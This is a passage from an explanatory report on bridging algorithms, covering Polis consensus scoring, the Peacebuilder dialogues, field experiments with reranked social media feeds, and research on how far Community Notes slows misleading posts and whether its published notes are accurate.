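A platform can instead look at how an item's ratings are distributed. Many ratings at both ends of the scale and few in the middle suggest that the item divides its audience. Ovadya and Thorburn call this signal response bimodality. Some researchers have trained a classifier on rating histograms that experts had labelled as polarised or not, and an item scores well if its histogram does not look polarised. This approach is easy to use because it requires no information about the raters, but for the same reason it can mislead. If only one party's supporters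 see a partisan post, its ratings may have a single high peak, like those of a post that everyone loves.

An exposure diversity score rises as more of the sources each person sees come from outside that person's usual range. It doesn't use any data on how people react. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that it measures bridging, because a platform's score could rise steadily even as posts from the other side made its users more hostile.

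A bridging score can measure positive interaction across divides. A platform would collect replies, reactions and shares, ask people to rate how positive a sample of these exchanges was, and train a model to predict the ratings for new ones. It would then combine the prediction with an estimate of how far apart the participants usually are, so a courteous argument between opponents scores higher than agreement between friends. Facebook ran similar experiments using what it called "diverse positive motifs", according to internal documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The model may rate sarcasm as positive, and the platform may pick a divide that doesn't matter, such as one between librarians and anglers, who may seldom talk to each other but have no conflict to resolve.

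Ovadya and Thorburn also discuss survey answers and the wording of posts as possible signals. Wording is the most convenient, because a language model can score a post for compassion or contempt before anyone has reacted to it. But the score is only a guess about how opponents will respond. Most field experiments on feeds have relied on such guesses.

### How Polis finds common ground

Polis is open-source software for public consultations, and Taiwan has used it to inform digital policy. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can also write statements for others to vote on.

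Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It reduces each person's row to a point on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. The k-means algorithm then divides people into two to five clusters by assigning each person to the nearest cluster centre. Polis chooses the number of clusters by measuring how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one.

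Statements can then be ranked by group-informed consensus, which is a form of diverse approval. For a statement $s$, the score is

$$\text{GIC}(s)=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g(s)+1}{N_g(s)+2}$$

where $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in cluster $g$ who agreed and $N_g(s)$ is the number who voted, including those who passed. Each fraction estimates a cluster's agreement rate, and the score multiplies the estimates together. The extra 1 and 2 stop a cluster's rate from reaching 100% because of a single vote.

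Suppose a town consults residents about its streets, and voters fall into a cluster A of 40 people and a cluster B of 10.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agreement overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the centre | 38 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 0.23 |
| Lower the speed limit near schools | 28 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.46 |
| Add more bicycle parking | 38 of 40 | 1 of 1 | 95% | 0.62 |
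| Close the ring road on Sundays | 38 of 40 | No votes yet | 95% | 0.46 |

A simple count would rank the car ban above the speed limit. Group-informed consensus reverses that order, because only a fifth of cluster B supports the ban.

Polis's formula can overrate a statement that opponents have not seen, because it pulls each cluster's estimated agreement rate towards 50%. When nobody in a cluster has voted, the estimate is exactly 50%, so the Sunday closure scores 0.464, just ahead of the 0.460 for the speed limit that 70% of each cluster supports. Organisers should therefore check the vote counts before announcing a consensus. Community Notes instead pulls scores with little evidence towards zero, which keeps such notes off the site.

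Scores from different consultations are not comparable. With many voters and 80% agreement in every cluster, a statement scores about 0.64 if there are two clusters and 0.33 if there are five.

### Clusters, axes and declared groups

Polis sorts people into clusters, while Community Notes places them along a continuous line. Clusters work well when there are several camps. If farmers, commuters and environmentalists all disagree with one another, one group has to go in the middle of a single line, and its support then looks like support from moderates.

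K-means produces clusters even when opinions vary smoothly. Two people on either side of a border between clusters may hold almost the same views, and their agreement will still count as consensus between camps. A continuous axis avoids these arbitrary borders. Community Notes raters form two camps on the political axis but a gradient on a second axis that researchers have found, so clusters would suit the first axis much better than the second.

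Organisers can also define the groups in advance, by nationality or religion for example. Everyone can then see whether their side counts, which is important when the sides do not trust each other. But someone has to choose the groups, and people may disagree along other lines.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used both declared groups and a continuous axis in dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. For declared groups, they scored each statement by the maximin rule:

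$$a_{\min}(s)=\min_{g}\,a(s,g)$$

Here $a(s,g)$ is the proportion of group $g$ that agrees with statement $s$. The rule becomes fragile when there are many groups. Participants cannot vote on every statement, so software predicts the missing votes, and one bad prediction for a small subgroup can make a statement fail. If each of ten subgroups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly falling below the threshold, a good statement has about a 40% chance of failing.

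Konya and colleagues therefore also fitted the Community Notes model to the votes and looked for statements with a high intercept and a factor near zero. They measured each statement's distance from an ideal point with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 2:

$$d(s)=\sqrt{f_s^2+(2-i_s)^2}$$

A statement with a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.8 is 1.3 away from this point, the same distance as a statement with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.7. A moderate slant therefore adds little to the distance, whereas X does not show any note with a factor beyond ±0.5. A statement went forward if it scored well enough on either measure.

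### The peacebuilder dialogues

The dialogues were held with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, because the organisers doubted that people would join a joint one before they trusted the process. The three groups then held a joint dialogue.

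Participants answered open questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. Promising answers were selected using bridging scores, and a language model then merged duplicates and drafted clearer versions, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Human experts reviewed the drafts, and participants voted on the results. This final vote matters because the earlier scores were based partly on predicted votes and applied to the answers before they were rewritten.

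The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region. At least 84% of participants on each side supported each statement. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an overview from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, reports that the five statements to world leaders had over 90% support on each side.

That is an impressive level of agreement in the middle of a war, but the participants already worked for peace, so the figures are weak evidence about Israelis or Palestinians in general. Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study, with no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the bridging scores added to what a skilled human facilitator would have found.

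High agreement can also come from vague wording. ICIP's overview warns that people agree more easily on platitudes about a harmonious future than on precise clauses for a peace agreement, and finds some of this vagueness in the peacebuilders' statements of values and visions. Two sides may both accept that a settlement should be "fair" while disagreeing about what fairness requires. A score based on approval alone cannot distinguish such a statement from a compromise on specific terms.

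### Replies that correct false claims

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues for using diverse approval to choose corrections in counterspeech, which means answering false or harmful speech with more speech instead of removing it. A correction has to reach the people who saw the false claim, and they have to believe it.

Suppose group A tends to believe a false claim and group B tends to doubt it. Peng and Grimmelmann argue that a reply only A likes probably repeats or defends the claim, while one only B likes may be accurate but is unlikely to persuade anyone in A. If both groups approve of a reply, B's approval suggests that it corrects the claim, and A's approval suggests that believers find it convincing. Platforms would also have less discretion, because users' votes would decide which reply to promote.

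This partly answers the complaint that people who distrust health authorities can block notes about vaccines. A note they reject probably would not have changed their minds. However, a note that only appeals to people who already doubt the claim may still inform readers who have no opinion yet, or make someone hesitate before sharing the claim.

The argument also holds only if one group already doubts the claim. If both groups believe it, their shared approval of a reply doesn't indicate that the reply is correct. Votes take time to collect, and Peng and Grimmelmann cite evidence that Community Notes does less to curb misinformation early in its spread. They suggest the algorithm may require too many ratings.

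### Controversial topics lose out

A consultation usually deals with one subject, whereas a feed ranks posts on every subject against one another. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined the effects of bridging in feeds, using 70 million URLs shared on Facebook. They found that a simple bridging score could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but could also push down links about controversial topics.

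"Censors" is a strong word for this, since the links remain on the platform. But few people scroll far enough to see a low-ranked post, so the effect on public discussion could be considerable. Part of the gain in quality might come from the shift to less controversial subjects, if reliable websites publish more of that material. Community Notes also favours such subjects. For example, X shows notes about scams far more often than notes about immigration.

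Milli and colleagues suggest that platforms may need to take topic into account to keep a range of subjects in view. The simplest way would be to compare each item only with others on the same topic. The invented example below illustrates this, using the lower of the two sides' approval rates as the bridging score.

| Article | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Bridging score | Overall rank | Rank within topic |
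|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing tomatoes | 85% | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 (gardening) |
| Pruning roses | 75% | 80% | 75% | 2 | 2 (gardening) |
| Making compost | 70% | 65% | 65% | 3 | 3 (gardening) |
| What a new abortion law changes | 60% | 45% | 45% | 4 | 1 (abortion) |
| The case for the law | 10% | 90% | 10% | 5 | 2 (abortion) |
| The case against the law | 90% | 5% | 5% | 6 | 3 (abortion) |

If the feed has room for three articles, the overall ranking fills it with gardening articles. Reserving one place for an article on abortion brings in the explanation of the law, the abortion article with the most support across the divide. So ranking within topics fixes the problem Milli and colleagues identified, at least in this example.

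It also requires someone to decide how many places each topic gets and where the boundaries between topics lie. The bridging score can't be used to set the number of places, and if the platform allocates them by engagement, the topics that make people angriest may get the most. Under a broad topic such as "health", recipes could displace articles about vaccines. If the platform instead split abortion into "restricting abortion" and "protecting access", each of the two partisan articles could come first in its own topic, and bridging would have achieved nothing.

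### Field experiments on reordered feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative feed rankings with the platforms' own. They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and randomly assigned each to an unaltered feed or to one of the five rankers, which altered the feed through a browser extension. Three of the rankers came from a competition among researchers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election.

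The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, which combined how warmly people felt towards each party's supporters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table gives results in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less polarisation.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | 0.019 |
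| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 | 0.017 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about liberals or conservatives | −0.020 | 0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | 0.018 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied leanings | −0.044 | 0.017 |

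Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. Individually, only Add News and the ranker that also demoted toxic content had significant effects. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, notes that the experiment lacked the statistical power to tell the rankers apart.

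Diverse Approval came closest to a bridging score, but it used a language model's predictions instead of real votes. The model rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 on both ratings, and its score was the lower of the two, as in maximin. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check these ratings against the opinions of actual Republicans and Democrats.

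This ranker also used a rough form of topic-aware bridging. It replaced political posts with other political posts, and added more if they made up less than 15% of the feed, to keep politics from disappearing. It did not protect particular subjects within politics. The ranker had no detectable effect on polarisation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.02, so an effect as large as that of Add News is still possible. It also started late, on 5 October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook.

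The pooled result is also fairly fragile. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes, and the effect on polarisation would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. They describe the effect as a 1.5-point fall, on a 0 to 100 scale, in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. That equals about two and a half years of the gap's recent growth in the United States, but the change in the gap is not significant on its own at the 5% level. About half of the estimated improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is a less appealing way to reduce polarisation than feeling warmer towards the other.

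Stray and colleagues found no significant effects on well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General social trust rose slightly, while participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X.

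The effects may be small partly because participants saw little of the altered feeds. They spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms on the computers where the extension worked, and it could not alter the feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new incentives. This is plausible, but an experiment that changes feeds only for scattered individuals cannot test it.

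*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that altered people's exposure to hostile posts on X without using a bridging score. According to its preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. They recorded three days of normal use and then altered the feeds for seven days.

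One part of the experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed. Afterwards, participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, on a scale of 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). The other part, with 529 people, added hostile posts, and those who saw the extra posts felt 2.48 degrees colder than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Adding about 11 hostile posts a day changed feelings by roughly as much as demoting 85, though the wide intervals make this comparison very loose.

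Reposts, likes and time on X did not change significantly. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in surveys within the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the study ended, so the change in feelings towards the other party may also have been brief.

Stray and colleagues regard their 1.5 points as similar to this result, but their figure measures the gap between the two parties, whereas Piccardi and colleagues reported warmth towards the other party. Both studies offer some evidence for demoting hostility. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, promoting constructive posts reduced polarisation significantly only when the ranker also demoted toxic ones, although the difference between the rankers with and without demotion could be due to chance.

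The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026) describes a smaller test of a bridging score based on real votes. Jason Burton and colleagues had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts about six topics. They showed another 1,000 people feeds of three posts and asked about their beliefs before and after. Posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved increased agreement between the two groups in some cases. Posts chosen for their popularity with the reader's own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet participants found these feeds more insightful. This was a brief online experiment about beliefs, so it cannot show whether months of using a bridging feed would make people like each other more.

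### What platforms have tried

Meta has used diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments, according to a leaked document that Stray and colleagues cite. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) recounts that in 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote posts about politics and social issues. This change removed part of the incentive to provoke people, but it did not reward posts for appealing to both sides.

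Removing engagement signals can also cause problems. The same review reports that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The engagement ranking had included measures of quality, which the chronological feed lacked.

X began testing diverse approval on ordinary posts in 2025. It looked for posts with likes from people who normally disagree, marked them for some Community Notes contributors and asked for feedback. Likes are much more common than note ratings, but they are a weaker signal because people like posts for being funny or cute as well as for being fair.

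Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for Bluesky and related apps. It would let users choose or create feeds of this kind, including on their phones. People who choose such a feed may already be less hostile than other users, so measuring its effect would still require random assignment.

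## What Community Notes has achieved, and whether agreement tracks accuracy

Community Notes has run at full scale for years, and X publishes the ratings, so outsiders can measure what it does. Once a note appears on a misleading post, people repost it roughly half as often as they otherwise would. But X publishes only about one in ten of the notes contributors propose, and most of those appear after the post has mostly finished spreading.

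### How much a note slows a post

Posts do not receive notes at random, and every post attracts fewer reposts as it ages. A fall in reposts after a note appears is therefore not enough to show that the note caused it. Researchers have to estimate how many reposts the same post would have received without the note.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of each note separately. They tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023, of which 6,757 ended up with a public note. To estimate what would have happened to each of these without its note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's history up to the moment its note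 went up. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour.

In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than their synthetic controls. The reductions in replies (21.9%) and views (13.5%) were much smaller. People still saw the posts but were less willing to endorse them in public, and some may have gone on believing what they read.

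Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found a larger effect in a larger dataset of 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each noted post with a similar one that had no public note, matching on features such as topic, tone and the author's follower count. They compared how reposts of the two changed around the time the note appeared. Reposts of the noted posts fell by 61.2% relative to the others, and the effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. Their 2024 preprint, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, reported an overall fall of 62.0%.

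The 46% and 61% estimates seem to differ mostly because they cover different dates. In the preprint, the estimated effect rose from about 25% in the programme's first two months to 70.5% by the end of the period. For March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, the monthly estimates range from 45.6% to 55.2%. So two quite different methods roughly agree when they cover the same months.

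X's own randomised test, run early in the programme, produced a smaller figure. According to Slaughter and colleagues, notes in that test made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. A test on individuals doesn't count the further reposts prevented when someone decides not to repost and so keeps the post from their followers.

The effect holds across the political spectrum. Among English-language posts, Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and 41.8% on left-leaning ones, even though Republicans are less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful. Chuai and colleagues found that notes had somewhat less effect on political posts than on others, and less effect when the author had many followers.

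### What "after the note" leaves out

These percentages only cover what happens after the note appears. The effect on a post's total spread also depends on how much of the spreading was still to come:

$$\text{fall in total reposts}=\text{fall after the note}\times\text{share of reposts still to come}$$

The posts in Slaughter and colleagues' treatment group averaged 1,975 reposts each, 259 (11.6%) fewer than the 2,234 they would have averaged without notes. If those 259 are 46.1% of the reposts still to come when the notes became public, then about 560 were still to come, a quarter of the 2,234. The other three quarters had happened before anyone outside the programme saw the notes.

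Splitting the noted posts into four equal groups by the speed of the note shows how much the delay matters:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts | Reposts prevented per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 673 |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 285 |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 95 |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2 |

Slaughter and colleagues warn that posts with fast notes may differ from the rest in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that speed alone causes the difference. In the slowest group, replies grew 27.0% faster after the note and views 13.6% faster, perhaps because the note drew attention to a forgotten post.

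Chuai and colleagues reach a similar total, 14.9% fewer reposts over a post's first 36 hours. Half of those reposts came within about six hours, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, missing the period when posts spread fastest. The average delay was 62.9 hours because some notes took days, while Bertani and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours from another dataset. Such averages depend heavily on how researchers treat very late notes, so the median is probably the better guide. Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

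### What authors do next

Some authors delete a post after it gets a note. Chuai and colleagues could see in X's data whether an author had deleted a post but not when, so they could not compare deletions before and after a note appeared. They instead compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with posts whose notes scored just below it. These posts should be much alike, except that only the first group got a public note. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts with public notes (103.4% in the preprint). If 10% of authors would delete their post without a public note, about 18% would delete it with one.

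A note may lead a user to delete a post without making them more careful afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, or the equivalent moment for similar posts whose notes never appeared. After a first note, the number of original posts they made changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%), and the number of misleading posts did not change significantly either. The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted 10.2% more after a note than comparable accounts, and there was weaker evidence that they also posted more misleading material.

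A GPT model judged how misleading the posts were, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its findings also fit poorly with earlier studies, cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), in which people posted less after receiving notes. Still, there is little reason to expect notes to improve the behaviour of the accounts that most need to change.

### Whether people trust notes

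*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,810 Americans, balanced by party. Participants saw 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw the posts alone. The other groups saw each misleading post with either a short flag from expert fact-checkers, a short flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining what was wrong.

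People trusted the notes 4.8 points more than the expert flags on a scale from 0 to 100. Both Biden and Trump supporters trusted the notes more, although the gain was only 2.3 points when Trump supporters saw a note on a post that suited their side. Notes also did the most to help people recognise misleading posts.

This trust seems to come from the explanation rather than from the crowd. When neither flag gave a reason, people trusted the community flag slightly less than the expert one. The experiment had no group that saw an explanation written by experts, so it can't show that people prefer community notes to a full professional fact-check. *Trust the crowd*, an experiment on claims about homelessness, comes closer to making that comparison. Its main result is that crowdsourced and expert fact-checks reduce confidence in false claims equally well.

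### How many posts get a note

The share of notes that X publishes has stayed low, rising only from 7.9% in the data up to January 2025 to 10.9% in the data from June 2026. The share is slightly higher when counted by post, because several people may write notes on the same one. Bertani and colleagues report that about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note get a public one.

Neither figure measures the share of misleading posts that get a note, because some proposed notes should fail and many misleading posts never have a note proposed. Researchers can't measure this coverage properly because they have neither access to every post on X nor a reliable way to tell which ones mislead, so they have to start from a list of known falsehoods.

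IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports on a review by NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, before the American midterm elections of November 2026. On 19 October, NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts that matched its database of debunked election claims. As of the next day, 176 had no note. One, which presented extended voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud, had gone without a note for more than seven months. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted four of the false claims himself, and none of those posts had a note.

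NewsGuard has a stake in professional fact-checking, and its sample was not random. The result also doesn't show how many of the 176 posts had a proposed note waiting for ratings. In an earlier NewsGuard study, 32% of the 250 most popular posts spreading false stories in the first week of the Israel–Hamas war had a note. The two samples are too different to show that coverage has got worse, but both suggest that most viral posts spreading falsehoods about politics and war don't get a note.

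Some posts lack a visible note because no contributor has written one, not because the consensus rule withheld it. X now lets any user with a verified phone number request a note. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each and found that contributors had written notes for only 53.6% of them. Political posts were less likely to get one.

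### The model spreads to other platforms

In 2025 Meta ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduced its own community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. YouTube and TikTok are testing similar systems, and TikTok's is called Footnotes. According to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, Meta began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026 as a step towards replacing its fact-checking programme. AFP is a paid participant in that programme, with fact-checkers working in 26 languages.

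Meta has released little evidence of results. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, cites Meta's chief information security officer, who posted that 900 notes had become visible in the first six months of the American launch. He contrasts this with the roughly 35 million Facebook posts that Meta labelled in the European Union over a similar period, using professional fact-checks. Mündges is arguing on behalf of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members have a lot to lose if Meta drops them. His comparison is also lopsided, because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. Even so, 900 notes in six months is about five a day across three huge platforms.

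### What changed when X dropped majority rule

Until 28 February 2022, a note became Helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. The switch to bridging lets researchers test whether the rule affects how contributors behave. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. They fitted the same matrix factorisation model to the ratings from both periods, so the differences they found come from the ratings, not from a change of formula.

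After the switch, raters and notes were less sharply divided into two groups on the viewpoint scale. The change was gradual, and it also appeared among contributors active in both periods.

Bertani and colleagues then mapped how contributors rated each other. They drew a positive tie from one contributor to another if the first mostly liked the second's notes, and a negative tie if the first mostly disliked them. They split each network into two camps so as to leave the fewest misfits, meaning negative ties within a camp and positive ties between camps. Before the switch, there were 74% fewer misfits than in the same network with its positive and negative ties shuffled. Afterwards there were 65% fewer, so the camps had become less distinct. Over the same period, contributors became harsher on each other's notes, with the share of negative ties rising from 32% to 39%.

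One explanation for the harshness is that new contributors have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match each note's eventual outcome. Bertani and colleagues suggest that Not Helpful is the easier rating to get right, because one obvious flaw justifies it, while a Helpful rating requires checking the sources.

It is unclear whether notes improved after the switch from majority rule to bridging. Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outside evaluators judge whether each one was helpful. Notes from after the switch scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Because the sample included notes regardless of their status, it tests whether contributors were writing better notes, not whether bridging was better than majority rule at selecting the good ones.

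None of this proves that the new rule changed anyone's behaviour. Everyone moved to it at once, so no group stayed on majority rule for comparison. The number of raters also roughly doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. Looking only at people active in both periods deals with that problem, but not with changes in the news. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four days before the switch, and notes about that war divide raters along a rather different line from ordinary party politics. A change of subject could have made the two political camps look less distinct even under the old rule, and Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics to test this.

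### Are the published notes accurate?

The best-known figure comes from Allen and colleagues (2024), who put the accuracy of published notes about COVID vaccines at 97%. This is reassuring because a wrong note about vaccines could do real harm. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, conclude from this research only that Helpful notes tend to be accurate in at least some domains.

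Published notes can be highly accurate even if the consensus rule does not select for accuracy. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 notes, 800 of them accurate, and X publishes 80, of which 97% are accurate. An accurate note then has about a 10% chance of publication and an inaccurate one about a 1% chance, so agreement is a strong sign of accuracy. But if 970 of the proposed notes had been accurate, the rule would have done no better than choosing 80 at random. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the unpublished notes as well. In both cases, X leaves more than 700 accurate notes unpublished.

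Requiring agreement between political sides should improve accuracy. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) recounts that contributors are more likely to flag posts from the other side as misleading and to rate notes from their own side as helpful. If the two sides' biases pull in opposite directions, requiring support from both removes some of the error, though it doesn't correct mistakes that both sides share. In laboratory studies, groups of as few as 15 ordinary people have identified misinformation as accurately as professionals, and politically balanced groups do better than one-sided ones.

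Some of the accuracy also comes from professional fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues cite research in which at least 5% of English-language notes linked to a fact-checking organisation, rising to 7% of notes rated Helpful. They also cite a report by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, which found that X published 12% of notes that cited a fact-check and 8.3% of notes overall. Both sets of figures imply that notes citing a fact-check are published at about 1.4 times the average rate, which is less than the doubling that Mündges claims. Citing a fact-check may not be the cause of the higher rate, since contributors can only cite one when somebody has already debunked the claim.

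Direct reliance on fact-checkers is small, and Stewart and colleagues call it minimal, but it could still matter for difficult claims that volunteers can't check from their desks. Meta's funding was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checkers in 2024, and 30% of the organisations in an industry survey expected to cut their output after losing it. A platform that replaces fact-checkers with volunteers may therefore leave the volunteers with less to cite.

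### Do partisans hold facts hostage?

Mündges argues that platforms let partisans "hold facts hostage" when they require agreement from people who usually disagree. A claim about when polling stations close is true or false regardless of what raters think, but even a note with unanimous support on one side needs about 60% approval from the other.

The evidence suggests that requiring agreement keeps many accurate notes from being published. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, finding that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation had failed to win enough agreement. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* summarises work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that accurate notes are less likely to become Helpful the more polarising the subject. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check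 the Midterms*, an election researcher who now runs a note-writing bot similarly complains that raters may not publish a correction even when it is accurate and neutrally worded.

"Hostage" implies bad faith, which these figures can't establish. A rater who sincerely thinks a note is wrong blocks it just as effectively as one who knows it is right. Some of the missing notes failed only because they got too few ratings. More raters would fix that, but they wouldn't help an accurate note that one side rejects.

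The main defence of the rule is that a correction has to persuade people as well as be right, an argument Peng and Grimmelmann made about replies. Surveys cited by Chuai and colleagues found that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats think fact-checkers are biased, so a professional label is less likely to persuade many of the people it is meant for. Chuai and colleagues also found that notes with higher helpfulness scores, and so with broader agreement, reduced reposts more. This fits the idea that agreement makes a note more effective, but it is not conclusive, because all of those notes had already passed the threshold and nobody can observe how readers would have reacted to the notes that X kept hidden.

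The other defence is that the rule prevents false positives, meaning wrong or unfair notes on posts that deserve none. Such a note would presumably halve the further spread of an accurate post and reduce the trust the system depends on. The 97% figure suggests that false positives are rare, at least on vaccines. It is much less clear whether they are rarer than under majority rule or professional checking. Finding out would require applying different rules to the same notes and checking the results, which the 2022 comparison did not do.

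Agreement looks like decent evidence that a note is accurate, but a lack of agreement is very weak evidence that it is inaccurate. That is acceptable if notes are one safeguard among several, but a serious problem if a platform or its readers treat every post without a note as fine. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people may take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate, though their study could not test this.

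### Combining notes with professional fact-checks

In March 2026, the Oversight Board also expressed "serious doubts" that community notes could meaningfully address misinformation linked to harm, in a passage quoted in Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*. It cited delays, the small number of published notes, and their dependence on reliable information from elsewhere. Meta had asked the Board only which countries to leave out when expanding the programme beyond the United States, but the Board chose to comment on the programme itself. Meta funds the Board, which makes the criticism more striking. Full Fact, however, is a British fact-checker that gave evidence to the Board and welcomed the result.

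The European Fact-Checking Standards Network wants platforms to keep both systems and connect them. Some of its proposals, as Mündges describes them, would not change the consensus rule. Fact-checkers could see proposed notes and user flags early, so they can start work before a claim goes viral. Platforms could match an existing fact-check or approved note to every post that repeats the same claim. X already does a version of this by automatically adding a note to other posts with the same image or link. Matching is probably the easiest way to make each note more useful, since people have already done the slow work of rating it.

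The network's "fast lane" would go further by letting certified fact-checkers publish notes immediately, or verify other contributors' notes so that these skip the vote when time is short. This would address both the delay and the partisan veto. Chuai and colleagues' simulation suggests that fast-lane notes could cut a post's total reposts by about half, instead of 15%, if they appeared within two hours and worked as well as ordinary notes.

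Fast-lane notes might not work as well, though, because they would lack the support from both sides that X's present notes have. People who distrust fact-checkers could reasonably see them as the old fact-checking system under a new name, and their distrust might spread to notes that did go through a vote. A platform could limit the damage by labelling fast-lane notes clearly and letting later ratings decide whether they stay up. It could also measure the damage by showing fast-lane notes to a random half of users and comparing how the two halves later respond to ordinary notes.

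## Training language models to write what opposed groups accept

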